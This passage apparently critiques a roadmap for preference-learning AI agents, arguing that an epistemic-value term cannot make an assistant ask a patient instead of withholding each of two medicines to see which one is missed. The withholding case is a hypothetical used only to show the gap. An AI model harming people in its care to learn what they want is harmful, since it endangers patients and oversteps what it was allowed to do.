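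An accurate model of someone's preferences also doesn't make an agent care about those preferences. A fraudster, for example, benefits from knowing what a victim wants. In the roadmap, the agent acts on other people's preferences because the designers require it to, so its final goal still comes from the designers.

The information term could help by giving an assistant a reason to find out what people want when it is unsure, but it doesn't determine how. Suppose an assistant has no idea which of two medicines a patient would find harder to do without. It could ask, or it could withhold each medicine in turn and watch what happens. If both methods would settle the question, both have an epistemic value of 0.693 nats, and only the assistant's preferences can make it ask rather than withhold the medicines.
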